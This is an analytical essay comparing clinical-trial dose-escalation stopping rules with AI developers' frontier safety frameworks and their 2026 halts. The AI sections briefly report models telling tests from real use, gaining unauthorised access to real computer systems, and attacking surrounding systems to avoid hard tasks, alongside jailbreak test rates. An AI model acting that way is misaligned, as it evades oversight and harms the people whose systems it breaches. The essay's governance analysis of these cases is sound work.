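Under the Richmond doctors' approach, a sponsor needs the regulator's approval to loosen or tighten the template for the rest of the trial. Tightening requires approval because a stricter rule may mean that the drug has turned out to be riskier than expected. A doctor can thus stop dosing today without asking anyone, but can't change the rule for later cohorts without approval.

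European guidance has a similar asymmetry. A protocol may allow for a longer review between cohorts, but the European Medicines Agency expects a substantial amendment for any shorter one.

The case for a one-way override, which lets investigators stop a trial but not continue past the rule, is that sponsor pressure mostly pushes towards continuing. Even if that pressure keeps every worried doctor silent, the rule still applies, whereas a two-way override would let the same pressure lift every stop. Neither arrangement helps if the pressure has already changed the DLT count, since a 3+3 team that attributes enough DLTs to the disease never reaches a stop to override.

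### A worked example

The size of the difference depends on how good the judgment is and how strong the pressure is. Nobody has measured either, so the rates in this example are invented. A team uses the 3+3 design, and its committee vetoes half of the escalations that the rule would allow from a dose with a 40% DLT probability and a tenth of those from a dose with a 10% probability. Under a two-way override, pressure also leads the committee to lift 30% of all stops.

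If $E$ is the chance that the rule alone leads to escalation, $v$ the share of escalations that the committee vetoes and $r$ the share of stops that it lifts, then

$$P_{\text{one-way}} = E(1-v), \qquad P_{\text{two-way}} = E(1-v) + r(1-E)$$

| Arrangement | Chance of escalating at a 40% DLT probability | Chance of escalating at a 10% DLT probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 31% | 91% |
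| One-way override | 15% | 82% |
| Two-way override | 36% | 84% |

At the toxic dose, the two-way override does worse than the rule alone, even though the committee catches half of the dangerous escalations that the rule would allow. The rule already stops the trial 69% of the time, so there are fewer escalations to catch than stops that sponsor pressure could lead the committee to lift. The two-way override beats the rule alone at this dose only if the committee lifts fewer than about 22% of stops.

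The margin shrinks as the dose gets more dangerous. With the same veto rate, lifting more than about 10% of stops cancels the benefit of the vetoes at a 50% DLT probability, and the limit falls to about 4% at a 60% probability. A real committee would probably resist pressure better at a dose that was making most patients very ill, but it would have to resist almost completely to preserve the benefit.

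Now suppose that a series of trials makes 100 such decisions, 80 of them at the tolerable dose and 20 at the toxic one.

| Arrangement | Escalations from the toxic dose | Needless stops at the tolerable dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 6 | 8 |
| One-way override | 3 | 15 |
| Two-way override | 7 | 13 |

With these rates, the two-way override does worse than the rule on both counts. Lifting stops indiscriminately does little to help patients at tolerable doses, because few stops occur at those doses.

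The one-way override prevents three dangerous escalations but causes seven more needless stops. That tradeoff seems clearly worthwhile for healthy volunteers, who lose nothing when a trial stops, but it is much less clear for patients with advanced cancer.

The example assumes that pressure can lift stops but good judgment cannot, which is unfair to the two-way override. If the committee could instead tell the cases apart, and lifted half of the needless stops but only a tenth of the warranted ones, the chance of escalating would be 22% at the toxic dose and 86% at the tolerable one, or about four dangerous escalations and 11 needless stops in 100 decisions. A reasonable person could prefer that to the one-way override. The disagreement is about whether a committee can make this distinction from data on three or six patients while the sponsor waits, and the research on experts and formulas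 gives little reason to expect that it can.

Sponsors could replace the invented rates with real ones by keeping a table of decisions like the one suggested earlier for the quercetin trial. It would show how often committees lift stops and how often they veto escalations.

### What an independent committee can add

Another way to reduce pressure is to give the decision to people who don't feel it. Independent committees, usually called data monitoring committees, are standard in large late-stage trials but less common in early ones. Cytel's *Data Monitoring Committees for Phase 1 Clinical Trials* (2024) reports, from entries in a public trial registry, that over 25% of phase I trials starting in 2023 used one, up from 15% of those starting in 2010. Cytel sells services to such committees, and its figures cover all phase I trials, not only those with dose escalation.

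A data monitoring committee's powers matter more than whether a trial has one. According to Cytel, the sponsor's own staff have traditionally decided both what counts as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and which dose comes next. A committee typically doesn't take over the DLT decision, so it may disagree about whether an event was a DLT without changing the count. It makes recommendations about the next dose, but the sponsor is free to reject them.

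The members also work more closely with the sponsor than members do in late-stage trials. In a large randomised trial, a firewall keeps the sponsor from seeing results by treatment group, but in a phase I trial without randomisation, everyone knows what each patient took. The sponsor can spend much of the meeting giving its view of the patients with DLTs, and the committee's private session may be brief. Independent members can still resist the sponsor's account of a case, but they will usually have heard it before they judge the case themselves.

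Nonbinding advice can still help when it is added to a binding rule. Suppose the committee in the example is independent and vetoes escalations at the same rates, but the sponsor ignores 30% of its vetoes. If the sponsor must still obey every stop that the rule requires, the chance of escalating is 20% at the toxic dose and 84% at the tolerable one. Under the two-way override, the chance was also 84% at the tolerable dose, but it was 36% at the toxic one. An advisory committee without a binding rule is a much weaker protection because the sponsor can ignore its advice without breaking any rule.

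Keeping insiders on the committee also has practical advantages in early trials. The next cohort may be waiting, the data consist of a few detailed case histories, and the doctors who treated those patients know things that the case histories omit. *Beyond the IDMC* argues that a fully independent committee may be impractical in small trials. But it concedes that only a few sites have enrolled patients early in a trial, so the committee may hear a narrow range of opinion when least is known about the drug.

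The case for insiders also assumes that the investigators on the committee take an active part. A commentary in The Cancer Letter on phase I cancer trials argues that they often don't. It describes large trials run by contract research organisations, in which doctors at the sites do little more than enrol patients and fill in forms, and medical monitors may have limited experience of drug development. This is one critic's view, but where it is right, doctors are unlikely to use a veto even if the protocol gives them one.

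### What current guidance asks for

FDA regulations require an independent committee only for certain emergency research, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The agency proposed updated advice in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that would replace its 2006 guidance. The draft is still not final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

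For dose escalation, the draft can support either choice. Cytel quotes a passage that questions the value of committees in trials with quick enrolment and short follow-up, since a committee may not have time to affect the trial. But the draft also describes committees as useful where experience is limited or the treatment may cause serious unexpected harm, and both are normal in a first-in-human trial. The FDA was firmer in a 2018 draft on expansion cohorts, the extra groups that sponsors add to an early trial to learn more about a drug. The Cancer Letter reports that this 2018 draft called for an independent safety assessment or data monitoring committee in every first-in-human trial with several such cohorts.

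The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, sets international standards. The final version of its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), known as E6(R3), has an adoption date of 16 June 2026. RAPS's *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice* lists the responsibilities and composition of ethics committees among its subjects. That topic is more relevant to outside approval than to the committee that picks the next dose.

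A second ICH text, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), or E20, is a draft on trials that change according to a plan as results come in. Dose escalation trials fit that description, but E20 focuses on confirmatory trials, the late ones that test whether a drug works, according to slides by Bretz, Rantell and Koch, *Development of the ICH E20 Guideline on Adaptive Designs in Clinical Trials*. Under E20, sponsors should include records of the independent committee's deliberations, with its discussions of each adaptation, according to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*. Such records would be just as useful in early trials, because an inspector could see whether a committee followed the rule and who argued against it.

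*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised the draft guideline overall but complained that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one.

Existing US guidance on adaptive designs is closer to a two-way override. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the guidance allows a monitoring committee's recommendations to deviate from the planned algorithm. That is sensible for a committee of outsiders, who have no particular reason to favour continuing, but it does not justify giving the same freedom to a committee of sponsor staff and investigators.

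### Making the sponsor ask

A binding rule or a one-way override has force because amendments need outside approval. Once the rule has stopped the trial, a sponsor that wants to continue must explain in writing why the proposed dose is safe and persuade a reviewer who gains nothing from the decision. If nobody can agree, dosing stays stopped until someone makes a convincing case for resuming. At an ordinary committee meeting, by contrast, an uneasy doctor has to speak up against colleagues to prevent the next dose.

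This is close to the slow, difficult procedure that Kydland and Prescott had in mind. The sponsor can still plan as much flexibility as it likes beforehand and ask the regulator to approve it with the rest of the protocol. The E20 draft similarly separates planned from unplanned changes. Its definition of an adaptive design, as Bretz and colleagues quote it, covers only "prospectively planned modifications".

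The procedure has weaknesses. Reviewers mostly see what the sponsor sends them, so they can't refuse an amendment they never receive, as the unsubmitted revisions at Penn showed. A sponsor can also legally avoid the procedure by writing broad restart conditions into the original protocol. Regulators face some pressure too, since governments compete to attract early trials. If reviewers approved nearly every request to resume, the requirement would do little except delay trials. Regulators could show whether this happens by publishing how many requests to resume after a stop they receive, how many they refuse and how long their decisions take.

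### Patients left on too low a dose

The serious objection to the one-way override is that it makes trials more likely to stop escalating too early and gives their own staff no way to correct the error. In the example, where each of five doses has a 10% DLT probability, the rule alone has a 39% chance of stopping the escalation at one of them. Adding the committee's vetoes raises that chance to 64% if every veto ends the escalation. Most such trials would then end at a dose that is too low, and the sponsor might abandon a drug that would have worked at a higher one.

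A veto doesn't have to end the escalation. A committee that is worried but unsure can treat three more patients at the same dose and then reassess, so 64% is the worst case. A design such as BOIN also makes a dose reduction less final than the 3+3 does, because the team can often return to the higher dose.

Outside approval can deal with many of the remaining cases. Suppose every stop under the one-way override goes to an outside reviewer, who reopens half of the needless ones and a tenth of the warranted ones. The chance of escalating is 91% at the tolerable dose and 24% at the toxic dose, compared with 91% and 31% under the rule alone. Over the five tolerable doses, the chance of ending the trial needlessly falls from 64% to 38%. These rates are invented too, but they show that a reviewer needn't be especially perceptive to reverse most of the increase in needless endings caused by the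 override.

A two-way override with the same rates would give the same figures without the delay. The argument for sending the question outside therefore depends entirely on whether outsiders are better than insiders at telling needless stops from warranted ones. Outsiders know less about the patients but have less reason to want a particular answer. Nobody has tested which difference matters more, though the sponsor can use its application to give outsiders much of the knowledge they lack and has no similar way to make insiders more detached.

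The delay does harm, especially to small companies and to patients with advanced cancer, some of whom won't live to join the next cohort. In trials with these patients, narrow restart conditions in the original protocol would shorten the delay. But a doubtful stop is easier to remedy than an injury from the next dose, because the sponsor can ask for a review for as long as the drug exists.

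## How binding are the if-then commitments that AI developers have written?

Some AI developers have written stopping rules for themselves, called if-then commitments. The developer states that if one of its models reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain safeguards in place or halt until it can. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such rules in a 2023 post on responsible scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the halt as a delay in the model's release or further development.

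Developers publish these commitments in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

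### A framework beside a trial protocol

| Part of a trial protocol | Counterpart in a framework | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of a DLT | Capability threshold | A DLT is harm that has already happened, while a threshold describes harm that a model could help cause |
| Grading of side effects | Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do | The developer can usually change the tests without asking anyone |
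| Stop, or a lower dose | Required safeguards, or a halt | The developer can often add safeguards and carry on |
| Safety review committee | Company executives, sometimes with the board | No doctor with a separate duty to participants takes part |
| Substantial amendment | New version of the framework | The company approves it |

The comparison with dose escalation trials is weak in some places. A misused model could injure people who, unlike trial participants, never consented to the risk. An AI developer that stops may also leave the public exposed to rivals' models, whereas stopping a trial doesn't expose its participants to a rival's drug. Finally, models can behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

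### How exact the triggers are

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Someone has to judge how much help is significant, so this threshold can't be checked by counting, as a rule of two DLTs in six patients can.

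The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The company also treats it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about $9^2 = 81$.

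Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The wording in version 3.0 could mean either that progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, the company chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. In version 3.4, it addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools bring it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed then, even though AI had doubled the rate, because it sees no strong reason to expect acceleration.

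That reasoning is sound if the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement. But a regulator reviewing a similar change to a DLT definition would ask whether any result so far met the wider definition, and an outsider could reasonably ask the same here. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out an earlier, lower threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

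OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability, including biological and chemical, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as strengthening that requirement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog blog ailabwatch calls the new version better structured but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

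Developers can also change which dangers their commitments cover. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 companies' documents, reports that Google DeepMind still covers harmful manipulation. A model could therefore cross a threshold at one company that does not exist at another.

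Stelling and colleagues also report that Elon Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, then left them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. In a trial, though, a regulator would have had to approve the change.

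### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge was still in force in May 2025. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the company could deploy a model only if it was far enough from the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

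Anthropic had already loosened other parts of the policy in October 2024. It replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

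Anthropic disclosed several lapses at the same time. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area were not designed to show a safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It justified the longer interval by saying that rushed tests were worse. That may well be right, but a trial sponsor that held a safety review three days late could not give itself another three months for the next one. Anthropic did explain its departures, however, while Park and colleagues found no such explanations in any of the 45 trial reports they examined.

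In May 2025, Anthropic also decided that its security standard for a certain class of model did not have to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger from such models was many users getting around the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the company narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it, when a sponsor's judgment deserves least trust.

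Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced it as an update to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

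Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also come to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

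Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much it changes other developers' behaviour. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period (an invented figure). The chance of at least one catastrophe is $1-0.98^3$, or 5.9%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 4.0%. The pause would make the world less safe only if the risk from each of the other two rose above about 3%. If the developer that paused was more careful, with a risk of only 1%, a rise to about 2.5% would be enough. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its absence would make its rivals considerably more dangerous than they already are, and the policy contains no estimate of that effect.

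The argument also fits Kydland and Prescott's account of why promises get harder to keep. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a good safety record helps recruitment, since many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say that the pledge to pause was one of these practices, but a pledge can attract staff and goodwill for years before the company has to give anything up for it. By the time a pause looks like a large sacrifice, the company already has both. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule openly and before the situation it feared had arisen.

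### What remains of the pledge

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in certain situations, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
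| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | Yes, until it matches their overall protection |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| It is in a close race, and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| Its model crosses a weapons threshold but not the research threshold | No separate promise to delay, but it promises at least its current protections for such risks |

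Anthropic's promise to delay lapses in a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when commercial pressure to continue is strongest. It also lapses when information is missing, because Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. In a dose escalation trial, by contrast, missing safety data normally delay the next dose.

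Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to be more cautious than its policy requires, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As under a one-way override, Anthropic may always stop, but its policy now requires it to do so in only a few situations.

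The company added new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A nonbinding goal can therefore produce real work, but the company chose this one, set the deadline and graded the result, and missing it would not have stopped any model.

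Critics question whether a company in this position should set its own limits at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to build the most powerful AI, meant to let it lead on safety, induces others to race. If so, Anthropic's presence at the frontier may make its rivals more dangerous, and a pause could help more than the calculation above suggests.

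### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's written commitment to halt is firmer than Anthropic's. Its 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Because OpenAI also writes the safeguard standard, it can end the halt by specifying a standard and judging that it has met it. This is similar to a sponsor writing its own restart conditions after the trial has stopped.

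*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An outsider could verify the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend mostly on OpenAI's own assessment, which it would make under competitive pressure.

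Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses what the company calls critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues find that Google DeepMind covers more kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI research, than any other company they reviewed. But its commitments rely heavily on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

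All three companies have thus made some of their duties depend on what competitors do, whereas a trial sponsor cannot justify a higher dose by pointing to a rival's. Each clause is defensible by itself, since one company's restraint does less good if no others show any. But Stelling and colleagues warn that together the clauses could lower everyone's standards. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may relax its requirements in response, and a third can then cite both as a reason to relax its own.

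### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored the criteria under three of the headings and another scored those under the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

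Under their standard, a company that can't achieve the safeguards a threshold calls for should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. They give more credit to a firm promise ("we will") than to a discretionary one ("we may consider").

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting limits | Safeguards | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
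| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. All 12 companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limit.

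The totals are low partly because companies are being compared with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The last row of the table is better evidence that companies could do more. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

These scores are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for the version that still contained the pledge to pause. By the same method, the weaker pledge in version 3.0 would probably lower the score, though the new Risk Reports and outside reviews might offset some of the loss.

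### Who has to approve a change

No outside body has to approve a change to Anthropic's policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a change until it is in force.

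Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for instance, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast. Trial sponsors amend their protocols too, but they need outside approval for substantial changes.

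Decisions about individual models also stay inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve it too. Their approval is a useful check on the most tempting argument for continuing, but a weaker one than the consent of someone outside the company.

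Outside reviewers can comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports but can't block anything. Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings could arrive more than a month after the board saw it, and the company may already have acted by then. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

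The company's staff may be the stronger check. At least 200 employees see each report in full and can flag suspected breaches anonymously. At Penn, by contrast, the ethics committees depended on summaries that the FDA later called misleading. Few other companies describe comparable arrangements. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

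### What the law requires

Governments have begun to give these documents some legal force. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may get the explanation only after the change.

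Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a developer that promises to halt at a measurable threshold risks a penalty that a developer with vaguer promises avoids. The penalty is small in any case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion soon after its shares began trading in November 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of the company's value.

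Some companies now keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own plans. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and thezvi complains that the company will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties in California and the EU, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. There may be good reasons for the separation, since legal duties and company plans cover different ground, but it may leave the well-known promises to halt outside the document that a court would enforce.

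In the European Union, the AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The regulator therefore has the framework and a standard to judge it against, while California does not provide for both. New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which GovAI counts among the laws built on company frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

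The federal government has so far relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be endangered if even one company retreated from its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

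On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a link between the pace of development and the progress of safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. The authorities could block a model's training or use under certain conditions, including when its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This power would come closest to a clinical hold, because the company would no longer make the decision.

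For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which is a fair reason for the shorter period and also the best argument for a law that binds everyone. Anthropic has also promised a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

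Supporters of regulation disagree about whether Amodei's proposal is strong enough. thezvi backs independent audits but doubts that they would constrain companies, since a company could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule while evading its purpose. He also writes that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their bill would replace the developer's if-then commitment with a limit that no developer could revise.

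## What have AI developers done when a threshold was reached?

OpenAI's promise to halt development first applied in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Most of the year's other halts followed incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and no capability threshold required those halts.

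The developer itself made every decision in the table.

| Decision in 2026 | Did a written condition require it? | What outsiders could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks after a July breach | No | The company's announcement on 18 August |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra on 7 August | Partly | The announcement, but not which work stopped |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical and clears it for release on 1 September | Yes, it required safeguards first | Published test results, and the limits on the released model |
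| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September | Only for the activity that set off the alarm | The company's account, three weeks after training resumed |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Not one that outsiders could apply | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic pauses some training and testing | No | The company's account, once most training had resumed |

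### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it disclosed this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's latest tests and expert assessments left open whether Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

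OpenAI's halt was partial, and its 2025 framework probably required no more. Under that framework, OpenAI promises to halt only once a model has reached the Critical level. If a model is only forecast to reach it, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development. The company also acted before it was sure, much as a doctor might stop dosing before knowing whether the drug caused a reaction.

The rule itself was a bigger problem, because the framework gave examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before it had a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later the company declared that the Critical level had been reached under the old definition, apparently before the new version was finished. OpenAI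 was therefore working out what a Critical model needs during the same weeks that it wanted to continue developing one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. It also announced that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that the model would be available soon. Outsiders had known since 7 August that a Critical rating was possible, but they learned of the rating and the clearance together, so they had no time to object in between. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

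The evidence for the rating looks solid. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched it break into well-protected software through previously unknown flaws. A Critical rating obliged the company to do more before release, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

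On the safeguards, commercial interest pointed the other way, and the evidence is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, though other safeguards might have caught it. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them to avoid very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests, just as a cohort with no DLTs is more reassuring when it has more patients. At 95% confidence, no attempts in 20 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, and none in 300 with a rate of up to 1%.

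Under the framework, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. The internal Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the head of safety systems and several other senior people with safety backgrounds had recently left, so fewer people may have been in a position to object.

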